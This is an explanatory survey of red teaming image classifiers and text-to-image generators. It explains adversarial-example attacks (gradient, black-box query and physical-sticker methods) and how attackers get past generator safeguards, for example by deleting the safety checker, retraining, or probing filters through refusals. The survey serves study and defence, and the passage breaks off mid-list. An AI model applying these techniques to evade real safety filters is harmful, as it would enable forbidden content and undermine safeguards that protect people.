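# Red teaming generative models, and adversarial testing of image classifiers and diffusion image generators

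## What red teaming tests, and how image classifiers and image generators work

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its failures before a malicious attacker does. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, is a "structured testing effort" to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often under controlled conditions and with the system's developers. Much of this testing has targeted two kinds of image system. Image classifiers take a picture and return a label such as "stop sign". Researchers have attacked neural-network classifiers since 2013. Image generators take a written description, called the prompt, and return a picture. They became a common target once the public could use them, from 2022 on.

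Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace the term "red teaming" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran simulations for the US government in which a red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computing in the 1980s by having independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. The term spread through AI only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Majumdar and colleagues think the practice has narrowed, because military red teams questioned whether a plan made sense at all, while AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model. Most published attacks on image systems also look for such flaws.

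### Searching instead of sampling

A red teamer picks inputs that look likely to make the model fail, often using the result of one input to choose the next. A benchmark instead scores the model on a fixed set of inputs. For example, running a thousand typical prompts through an image generator and counting the bad pictures gives an estimate of how often it produces them in typical use.

Searching for failures is more useful than random testing when failures are rare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so they can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. An attacker who can work out which input causes a failure needs only one try.

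In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), OpenAI wrote of its own practice that red teaming alone does not measure how likely a model is to produce harmful content or how severe the harm would be. The findings can instead be "seeds" for an evaluation. Testers find a problem, developers generate more examples of it, and experts label them. The labelled set then serves as a fixed evaluation for later models. OpenAI also has its red teamers look for ordinary requests that lead to harmful outputs with no attacker involved.

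A red team that finds no failures has shown only that the attacks it tried didn't work. How strongly this suggests that other attacks would also fail depends on how hard the team tried.

### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues treat it as part of any defence, because without one no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. An attack must also stay within the threat model to refute that claim. If a defender claims to withstand changes up to a certain size, an attack that uses larger changes may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.

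*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) writes a classifier as a function $C$ and the true label of a picture as $y$. An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label, $C(x^{adv}) \neq y$, while a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label that the attacker chooses, $C(x^{adv}) = y^*$. One kind of error can matter more than another. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries much more about malicious programs that pass as harmless than about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

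*Abilities* are the changes the attacker may make. For images, researchers usually set a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, and require $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures the distance between the original picture $x$ and the altered picture $x'$. Under the most common measure, the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. A typical budget is 8/255, or eight steps on the 255-step brightness scale, a change viewers will barely notice.

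White-box and black-box attacks differ in the attacker's *knowledge* of the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute with them. For example, a researcher downloads an open classifier, calculates whether brightening each pixel of a stop-sign photograph would make the label "stop sign" less likely, and adjusts the pixels accordingly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. For example, a tester types a prompt into a commercial image generator, gets a refusal, rewords the prompt and tries again. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning also includes grey-box attacks, in which the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's architecture but not its parameters.

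Carlini and colleagues defend giving attackers white-box access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography. It says that a defender should assume the enemy knows how the system works and keep secret only something small and replaceable, like a key. A model that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box ones, but the converse does not hold. Attackers who lack white-box access can also build an attack on a model they own and use it against the target model, a method called transfer.

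A threat model should separately state the number of attempts an attacker gets, which many studies mention only in passing. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. A safeguard that stops 99% of attempts therefore has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts, and an attacker who learns from each refusal should do better.

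### How an image classifier works

To a classifier, a picture is a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), 150,528 in all. The network turns this list $x$ into one score $s_k$ for each class $k$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability.

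During training, a loss measures how wrong the network is. The usual choice is $L = -\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the true class $y$. The loss is about 0.1 when $p_y$ is 0.9 and 2.3 when $p_y$ is 0.1. Developers compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, then adjust the weights to reduce the loss.

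An attacker runs the same calculation but keeps the weights fixed and computes $\nabla_x L$, the gradient with respect to the *input*. This gradient has one entry per pixel value. If the entry for some value is 0.3, raising that value by 0.01 raises the loss by roughly 0.003. That effect is tiny, but the attacker can change all 150,528 values, each in the direction that raises the loss. Gradient attack algorithms differ mainly in how they take these steps and keep the change within budget. The result is an adversarial example, an input altered to make the model give a wrong output.

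Carlini and colleagues write the quantity that a tester would like to know as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\, D(x,x') < \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

This formula finds, for each test picture, the permitted alteration that most harms the performance of the model $f$, then averages the harm over all pictures. The average is easy to estimate from a sample, but the maximum is usually intractable, so testers use the most harmful alteration their attack could find. A real attacker may find a more harmful one. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, also depends on the attack used, and a weak attack overstates it.

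### How a diffusion model makes a picture from text

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator from 2022, is a convenient example because researchers can examine its components.

Its developers first trained a compressor that shrinks a picture to a small grid of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder that turns the latent back into a picture. In the early versions a 512 by 512 image has 786,432 values and its latent has 16,384. They then took the latent $z_0$ of a training picture and mixed it with random noise $\varepsilon$:

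$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\; \varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the step $t$ grows, so $z_t$ is almost pure noise at late steps. The network takes $z_t$, the step number and the picture's caption as input, and training adjusts it to predict $\varepsilon$ accurately. Because the network can estimate the noise in $z_t$, it can also be used to remove that noise.

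To generate a new picture, the program does the following.

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a set of vectors, the text embedding $c$. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) gives CLIP as an example of such an encoder; its developers trained it to match pictures with captions.
2. A random number generator fills a latent with pure noise. The starting number, or seed, decides which noise.
3. The network predicts the noise in the latent, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt.
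4. The program exaggerates the difference between the two predictions: $\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\varnothing} + w(\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_{\varnothing})$. At $w = 1$ this is the plain prediction for the prompt. Users commonly set $w$ to around 7, which ties the picture more closely to the text.
5. The program removes some of the predicted noise and goes back to step 3, typically for a few dozen rounds.
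6. The decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

The network receives only the prompt's embedding, not its words, so an attacker can steer the picture with a string that looks like nonsense to a person, as long as its embedding lies in the right place. The same prompt also gives a different picture for each seed, so it may produce a forbidden image on one try and a harmless one on the next.

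Some current products are built differently. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the company's newer image generation as embedded in the architecture of GPT-4o itself, unlike the earlier DALL·E 3 series. White-box attacks on a separate text encoder or noise predictor apply directly only to generators that have those parts.

### Where safeguards sit

*NSFW-Classifier Guided Prompt Sanitization for Safe Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) groups protections for image generators into filtering the training data, fine-tuning the model, guiding the generation process, and filtering the finished image. Many services also filter the prompt, and each type of protection poses a different problem for an attacker.

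| Place | What the developer does | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Removes pictures of the forbidden kind before training | Get the model to assemble the subject from things it did learn, or train it further on new pictures |
| Model weights | Changes the weights so that the model no longer depicts a subject (concept erasure) | Find an input that still reaches whatever the change left behind |
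| Generation | Steers the denoising away from unsafe content | Find content that the steering misses, or switch it off |
| Prompt filter | Blocks or cleans suspicious requests | Find wording that passes the filter and still steers the generator |
| Output filter | Checks the finished picture and withholds it if unsafe | Get a forbidden picture that the checker scores as safe |

All of these defenses have weaknesses. According to *When Safety Collides* (2026), filters work in controlled settings but are vulnerable to adversarial prompts, and editing the model's weights can reduce image quality even for harmless requests. Steering during generation needs no retraining, but existing methods tend to handle one category of harm at a time, or to combine keywords from several categories without accounting for how the categories interact. Conventional filters also replace each blocked image with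 a black one, and *Disciplined Diffusion* notes that attackers can use these refusals to probe for the filter's boundary until something gets through.

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. Stable Diffusion's open release includes a safety checker for finished images, but anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete it. The only protections left are then those in the training data and the weights, and further training can undo even those. On a hosted service, attackers can't delete the safeguards, and the company can put several around one model and add more later. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that the company kept the foundations of the safety stack from ChatGPT Images 2.0 and added safeguards for new risks. Where a service runs several layers, one prompt has to get past all of them, so a successful attack on a bare model in the laboratory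 does not by itself show that the hosted product would fail.

### A wrong label and a forbidden output

An attack on a classifier succeeds when the label is wrong *for that input*. If someone replaces a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a dog and the classifier answers "dog", nothing has gone wrong. The attacker has to keep the picture a cat while changing the answer, and the perturbation budget is a rough way to make sure of that. An attack on a generator succeeds when the output is of a forbidden kind, whatever the input was. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, draw this contrast for language models, and it fits image generators equally well. Writing $G$ for the generator, $q$ for the prompt, $s$ for the seed and $J$ for the judge, the person or model that decides whether an output counts as a violation:

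- classifier: $C(x') \neq y$, with $D(x,x') \leq \epsilon$
- generator: $J(G(q,s)) = \text{violation}$, for any $q$ at all

Two attacks on a classifier can be compared if they use the same $\epsilon$, but prompts that break a generator have no such budget and so no common measure. Without a budget, an attacker may also retrain the model, which would be pointless against a classifier. Anyone who can retrain a classifier can trivially ruin its accuracy, so nobody counts that as an attack. But a person who retrains an open generator to remove its safeguards gets a model that produces forbidden images. NIST puts such aims in their own category for generative AI, "misuse enablement", alongside the older aims of disrupting a system, corrupting its results and extracting private information.

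The other difference is in how failures are judged. A test set for a classifier comes with the right answers, so a program can count the errors. For a generator, someone has to decide what is forbidden and whether a given picture contains it. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Against The Achilles' Heel*, a survey of red teaming for generative models, define the attack success rate as the number of adversarial queries that the model complies with, divided by the size of the test set. They found that studies differ mainly in how they detect compliance. Some search replies for phrases of apology, while others use a language model to classify the replies. The same outputs can therefore yield different success rates, aside from any judging errors.

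Both definitions can apply to the same product. A generator's prompt filters and output filters are themselves classifiers, so an attacker who gets a forbidden picture past an output filter has caused both a wrong label and a forbidden output. Lessons from attacks on classifiers therefore apply to these filters with little change.

Researchers have studied these failures in several ways, which answer different questions. A laboratory attack, run under a fixed threat model, can show that a failure exists and how much effort a capable attacker needs to cause it. A mathematical proof can establish what holds for every attack of a stated kind, as long as the real system fits the assumptions. Re-testing a published defence can show whether its reported strength came from the defence or from weak attacks in the original evaluation. Automated search can try many attacks on a closed product and compare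 failure counts across models, if the method for judging outputs is reliable. Human testers find failures that nobody had thought to program a search for. Observing products in public use can show what people make with image generators and how often the safeguards let it through, though the researcher controls neither the users nor the safeguards.

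## Laboratory attacks on image classifiers

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would make a neural network return a label of their choosing. With $r$ for the change and $y^*$ for the chosen label, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) = y^*, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

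The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness), so that the result is still a picture. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network, so they solved an easier problem instead:

$$\text{minimise } c\,\|r\| + L(x+r,\, y^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The loss $L$ is small when the network gives $y^*$ a high probability, and $c$ sets how much weight the size of the change gets. They tried different values of $c$ to find the smallest change that still produced the chosen label. The attack is usually called L-BFGS, after the optimisation algorithm they used.

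The attack worked on every network and picture tested. A classifier labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set "ostrich" after changes that a person could hardly see. The direction of the change mattered far more than its size. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits almost unreadable still left 51% of them correctly labelled, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

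The same changes also fooled other networks, though less reliably. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, into two halves and trained a network on each. Changes that fooled the first network on every test digit gave the second an error rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When the changes were about two thirds larger, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise of that size. A third network, which had a different design but the same training images as the first, got 98% wrong with these larger changes. In this small experiment, the attack worked better between networks with the same training data than between networks with the same design.

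Gradient attacks on classifiers already existed outside image recognition. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords. Deleting content can break a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. Against neural networks, the attack stalled because the gradients were close to zero for most malicious files, which made the networks seem much more robust than they were. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards the typical features of harmless ones, the attack had a usable gradient again and succeeded much more often.

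### One step along the gradient

The L-BFGS attack runs a separate optimisation for every picture. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and keeps only the sign of each entry. The attacker then moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$, up if that raises the loss and down if it doesn't. A pixel value whose gradient entry is 0.3 moves as far as one whose entry is 0.002, because the budget limits each value separately and the attacker gains nothing by moving a value less than the full amount.

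In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a classifier called GoogLeNet labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Changing each pixel value by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, made GoogLeNet label the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two versions look identical to a person. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a much larger change of 0.25 per pixel made another network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Because the confidence is so high, an operator can't catch these errors just by rejecting uncertain answers.

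### What a budget allows

Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, an attack can change a pixel value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128. Some authors scale pixel values from 0 to 1 and write this budget as 0.031, while others keep the 0 to 255 scale and write it as 8.

The $\ell_2$ norm measures ordinary straight-line distance instead:

$$\|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

An $\ell_2$ limit restricts the total change and lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. An $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5 lets the attacker shift one value by half the brightness range, or all 3,072 values by about 0.009 of the range, a little over two steps out of 255. A third measure, $\ell_0$, counts how many pixels changed, regardless of how much.

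Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built attacks for all three measures but declined to say which is best, since none matches human perception of similarity perfectly. The same budget can also have very different effects on different pictures. Researchers often allow a change of 0.3 on MNIST, which is 76 steps out of 255 and plainly visible. Goodfellow and colleagues defended a budget of this order by noting that each pixel in a scanned digit is essentially either ink or blank, so people can still read the altered digits easily. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, pointed out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly. A success rate therefore means little unless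 the budget and the type of picture are also reported.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient is reliable only close to the current picture, so a better attack takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues made this method, projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard test.

1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original picture.
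2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current altered picture.
3. Move every pixel value by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has gone more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the most harmful result.

Steps 2 to 4 as a formula, with $\Pi_\epsilon$ for the projection, are

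$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

Suppose the budget is 8/255, each step is 2/255, and a pixel value starts at 120. Four steps upward take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, and the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient later changes sign, the value can move back down, which is impossible with the single-step method.

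Random restarts help because an attack that only moves toward higher loss can get stuck at a poor local maximum. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images. The runs produced many different altered images, but their losses were very similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from two datasets of small images, and they acknowledged that gradient-based attacks might miss rare points with much higher loss.

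Mądry and colleagues also trained one network on attacked pictures to make it more robust. It correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures, 56.1% after the single-step attack and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Both attacks had a budget of 8/255. Testing with the single-step attack alone would have overstated the network's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

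PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the most harm. Carlini and Wagner, like Szegedy and colleagues, fixed the harm and looked for the smallest change $\delta$ that causes it. Their $\ell_2$ attack solves

$$\text{minimise } \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\left(\max_{k \neq y^*} s_k(x') - s_{y^*}(x'),\; -\kappa\right)$$

Here $s_k$ is again the network's score for class $k$. The first part of $g$ is the highest score among the other classes minus the target's score, so it drops below zero once the target leads. With $\kappa$ at zero, widening that lead does not reduce $g$ any further, so the optimisation then only shrinks $\delta$. A larger $\kappa$ makes the optimisation seek a clear lead, which produces confident errors but requires a larger change to the image.

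Much of the gain over earlier attacks came from choosing $g$ well. Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates and found that the best needed changes about a third as large as the worst did. The worst was the ordinary training loss, which most earlier work had used. Its gradient is tiny near the original picture and grows rapidly further away, so no single value of $c$ suits the whole search. Carlini and Wagner also wrote each pixel value as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(w)+1)$, which lies between 0 and 1 for every $w$, so the optimiser could change $w$ freely and still produce a valid picture. They used a binary search to find a suitable $c$ for each picture.

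They tested the attack on 1,000 pictures from each of three collections, and it reached the target label every time. Its $\ell_2$ and $\ell_0$ changes were between two and ten times smaller than those of the best earlier attacks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the $\ell_\infty$ version could produce any label they wanted by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel value. The fast gradient sign method quickly produces some wrong label, but it is poor at producing a particular one. On the same network, it reached a randomly chosen target 2% of the time, even when they tried different values of $\epsilon$.

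### Attacks without the weights

All of these attacks are white-box. A black-box attacker who wants to use transfer needs a model that resembles the target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* how to train one using only the labels the target returns. The attacker collects a few example pictures, labels them with the target, and trains a substitute network on those labels. The attacker then shifts each picture in the direction that most affects the substitute's output, labels the new pictures with the target, and retrains the substitute. After several rounds, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and sends the resulting pictures to the target.

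Papernot and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks for its customers. When they built the substitute from 150 MNIST digits, the hosted network misclassified 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples at a budget of 0.3. When they started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, it misclassified 78.72%. The second substitute labelled only 67% of ordinary digits correctly, but the attack only required its boundaries between classes to be in roughly the same places as the hosted network's. Models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples, and according to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), 800 queries were enough to build the substitute for the Google attack.

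These rates are less alarming than they look, because the researchers attacked classifiers that nobody else used, on an easy task and with a large budget. They had uploaded the digits and ordered the models for their own accounts. They did show, however, that hiding a model's weights gives little protection by itself.

Transfer works less well when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, dispensed with the substitute and estimated the gradient from the target's own answers. The attacker adds a small random pattern $u_i$ to the picture, then subtracts the same pattern from it, and compares the probabilities $P$ that the classifier gives the target label in the two cases. If adding the pattern gives the higher probability, the gradient points partly along $u_i$. Averaging over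 $n$ patterns of strength $\sigma$ gives

$$\nabla_x P(y^*|x) \approx \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\left[P(y^*|x+\sigma u_i) - P(y^*|x-\sigma u_i)\right]$$

and the attacker puts this estimate into PGD.

Many services don't return a full list of probabilities, and Ilyas and colleagues adapted the attack to two such cases. If the service returns only its top label and a score, the attacker starts from a picture of the target class and gradually blends in the original image while keeping the target label on top. If the service returns no score, the attacker adds random noise many times and uses how often the service still returns the target label as a rough score.

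They tested all three versions on an ImageNet classifier with random target labels and a perturbation budget of 0.05, or about 13 steps out of 255. The last column of the table uses the price they quote for a commercial image-moderation service, $2.40 per 1,000 queries.

| What the attacker can read | Success rate | Median queries per picture | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All class probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
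| Top label and its probability | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Top label only | 90% | 2.7 million | $6,500 |

The attack still worked when the scores were withheld, but each picture took over 200 times as many queries. Millions of near-identical queries would also be easy to notice. Ilyas and colleagues nevertheless got a targeted attack to work against Google Cloud Vision, a commercial product with thousands of unpublished labels.

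### Altered objects in front of a camera

In all these experiments the attacker gives the classifier exact pixel values. An attacker who alters a real object has to rely on a camera, and distance, angle, lighting and sensor noise all change what the camera records. Printed adversarial images could fool a classifier when a phone camera was held straight in front of them, but small changes in viewpoint often removed the effect.

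Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by optimising over many viewpoints at once. With $t$ for a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in lighting, their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\log P(y^*\,|\,t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\right]$$

The first term rewards a high probability for the target label, averaged over the transformations, and the second penalises visible differences. For solid objects, $x'$ is the surface colouring and $t$ is a computer rendering of the object from a random position. The method also simulated camera noise and the printer's colour errors.

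Researchers 3D-printed a turtle coloured to make an image classifier return "rifle", and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier returned "rifle" for 82 of the photographs, another wrong label for 16 and a correct one for 2. It labelled a baseball designed to be mistaken for an espresso as "espresso" in 59 photographs. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. Both attacks were white-box, and a wider range of viewpoints generally required a more visible change.

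Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, made a classifier misclassify a real stop sign as a speed limit sign. They optimised the changes over photographs of real signs under varying conditions, limited them to small patches, and printed them as black and white stickers that could pass for graffiti. They photographed the sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees, and the classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" every time. Some of these errors had small margins, and from one position the wrong label had 37% confidence and "stop" had 31%. They also filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 miles per hour, and the attack succeeded in 84.8% of the frames they sampled. Against a second classifier, it succeeded from 80% of the positions and in 87.5% of the frames.

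Eykholt and colleagues trained both road-sign classifiers and used their weights to design the stickers. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand before classifying it. With looser, partly random cropping, the first classifier's rate of "Speed Limit 45" answers fell to 70%. A car would instead need a detector that finds signs within a whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) found that these signs did not fool such detectors. Eykholt and colleagues reply that they later extended the method to attack the YOLO detector. Neither result shows what a complete car would do, since the car could compare many frames before acting.

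In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made the change conspicuous instead of hiding it. They designed a round sticker that pushes a classifier towards one label wherever it appears in the picture. When they put a sticker designed for "toaster" on a table and photographed the scene, the classifier returned "toaster" with 99% confidence. The attacker doesn't need to know the scene in advance or alter the object in it. Brown and colleagues note that one person could design a sticker and share it online for others to print. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) puts a pattern of dots on the camera instead of changing the scene.

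### Do attackers need small changes?

Unlike the patch, most of this research assumes that the attacker must keep the change too small to notice. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) argues that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should be able to name at least one realistic situation in which an attacker would have to follow them. Such a situation is hard to find for tiny pixel changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it down. Someone who wants to get a banned photograph past an automatic filter can crop it, mirror it or put a border round it, because the people it is meant for will not mind. The PDF attack does have realistic rules, because the file must still open and do its damage.

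Supporters reply that small budgets make a good test even if they describe few real attackers. Mądry and colleagues argue that a precise set of permitted changes gives designers a clear goal and a way to measure progress towards it. A rule such as "anything a person would not find suspicious" provides neither, because nobody can compute it. Passing the test is also necessary for any classifier that must withstand a freer attacker. An attacker who may change each pixel value by up to 30 steps may also change it by only 8, so a classifier that fails at 8 also fails at 30.

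This argument defends the small budget only as a minimum standard. A patch changes a few pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255. A classifier could score perfectly at that budget and still label a table with a patch on it "toaster". Brown and colleagues warned that defences built for small changes might not withstand larger ones like theirs. Mądry and colleagues themselves called for better measures of what looks similar to people. A good score at a small budget is therefore only weak evidence that a classifier is secure, though a bad score is strong evidence that it can be fooled.

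By that standard, nearly every ordinary classifier in these experiments did badly, and attacking them took little effort. Carlini and Wagner report that none of their attacks took more than a few minutes per picture. The experiments don't measure how often anyone outside a laboratory does this. The attackers were researchers, in several cases working on classifiers they had trained or ordered themselves, and every success rate applies only once somebody has decided to attack. The 84.8% for the stop sign is a share of video frames from one test drive, not an estimate of how many signs on real roads carry such stickers. Estimating that would require records of actual incidents, which these experiments did not collect.

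## Mathematical and mechanistic explanations of why classifiers can be fooled

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that classifiers are easy to fool because they behave too much like linear functions, and a linear function of very many inputs is fragile. Earlier explanations of adversarial examples had instead blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, perhaps combined with overfitting, in which a network memorises quirks of its training pictures.

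### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If an attacker changes the picture by $\eta$, the score moves by

$$w^\top \eta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \eta_i$$

The fast gradient sign method changes each pixel value by $\epsilon$, increasing it if its weight is positive and decreasing it if its weight is negative. This raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights.

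Suppose a linear classifier gives a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 to each of the 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values in a picture, and each value changes by 1/255. If every change has the same sign as its weight, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If a coin toss decides each sign instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{150{,}528}$ × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. In a two-class classifier that converts its score into a probability with the logistic function, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of a class from 5% to 95%, while a shift of 0.015 changes it by less than half a percentage point.

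This is why random noise is a poor substitute for an attack. It also suggests that depth has little to do with the problem, which Goodfellow and colleagues tested on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% after a single gradient step with a budget of 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from parts that behave almost linearly because this makes them easier to train.

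The linear account cannot fully explain why classifiers can be fooled. In an exactly linear classifier the gradient is the same everywhere, so recomputing it would barely help an attacker. Yet attacks that recompute it at every step, such as Carlini and Wagner's, are far better than the single-step method at making a classifier output a chosen label.

### A theorem about random convolutional networks

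In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved that something close to the linear account holds for a large family of convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and most classifiers in these experiments use this design. Most earlier proofs covered only fully connected networks, where every unit receives every value from the layer below.

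The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The network sorts inputs into two classes by the sign of its output.
- Its weights are independent random draws from a normal distribution, as they would be before training starts.
- The number of layers is fixed, and the layers do not widen too much from one to the next.
- The activation function, which is the nonlinear step after each layer, is smooth. This excludes the popular ReLU function (which replaces negative numbers with zero) but allows smooth versions of it.
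- The picture is large enough, and no input value exceeds 1 in size.

For any fixed input $x$ with $d$ values, one gradient step flips the answer of a network with random weights, with probability at least 95% over those weights. The step's length depends on the number of layers and the activation function, but not on the size of the picture. If most values of $x$ are well away from zero, the length $\|x\|$ grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the step has length of order $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. For a picture with 150,528 values, that is 1/388 of the picture's length, times an unstated constant. Attacks can't do much better in general, because even a random linear classifier needs a change of this order.

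The proof rests on three lemmas, each of which holds with high probability. The first says that the network's output at $x$ is no larger than some constant $a$. The second says that the gradient at $x$ has length at least $C$, so there is a direction in which the output changes quickly. According to the third, the gradient stays nearly the same close by: anywhere within a distance of $2a/C$, it differs from the gradient at $x$ by at most $C/3$. An attacker who follows the gradient for that distance therefore changes the output by at least

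$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} > a$$

which takes it past zero. The third lemma is the linear account in another form, since it means the network is almost linear over the distance that matters.

The theorem applies to networks with random weights, not trained ones. Training tends to push outputs away from zero, so the first lemma may well fail for a trained network. A random network also has not learned a task, so changing its output does not turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Still, the result shows that a network can be this fragile before any training.

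### Useful patterns that people can't see

Trained networks do learn from data, and Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that this is where much of the trouble comes from. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry the subject looks. With two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the true label:

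$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] > 0$$

It is robust if the correlation survives the worst change $\delta$ that the budget allows:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label, but small adversarial changes to the image can make it misleading. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use a faint texture as readily as a tail or an ear if both predict the label.

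To test whether such features exist in real photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to a person.

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.
2. For each training picture they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that sent each class to another one.
3. They altered the picture slightly so that the classifier returned the target class.
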